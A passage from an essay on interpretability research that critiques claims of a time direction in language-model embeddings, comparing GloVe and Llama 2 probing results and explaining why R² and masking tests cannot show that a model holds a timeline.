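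Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may not represent time itself. They list changes in topics, jargon and grammar as possible explanations, and describe the direction as tied to the events of the period.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static embeddings to test how much word associations alone can explain.

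| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Average of the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

GloVe gets more than half of Llama's R² without processing the name in context. Some of the clues it offers are trivial. For example, the names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as *organising*. Llama clearly does better, but mostly by choosing the right country or century. Within a century, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true years. The last row shows that perfect knowledge of the century is enough for an R² of 1.00, so a high R² is a poor test of a timeline. Similarly, a high R² on the speeches could come from identifying the president.

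Feuerstein and colleagues report that the date signal survived when they masked explicit clues, including years, events and people's names. They call these results preliminary and give no figures. If the results hold up, the direction depends on more than explicit clues such as "2019" in the text. But masking can't remove everything associated with a date. For example, a speech about smartphones is unlikely to be from 1988.

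Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* how robust such indirect clues are. They prove that word embeddings arrange the months in a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. When they deleted all the counts of months occurring together in Wikipedia, the circle still appeared in the right order, because words like *ski* occur more often with *December* than with *August*. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild it. By the same reasoning, ordinary vocabulary would produce a date signal that survives masking.

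In all of Feuerstein and colleagues' time data, the date of writing is also the date the text is about, so a direction found from it could follow either topics or the language of the time of writing. This hardly matters for sorting an archive, because a text's vocabulary is legitimate evidence of its date, but it matters for the claim that embeddings contain a timeline. Recent histories of the 1980s would separate the two, because a direction that follows topics should place them early and one that follows language should place them late.
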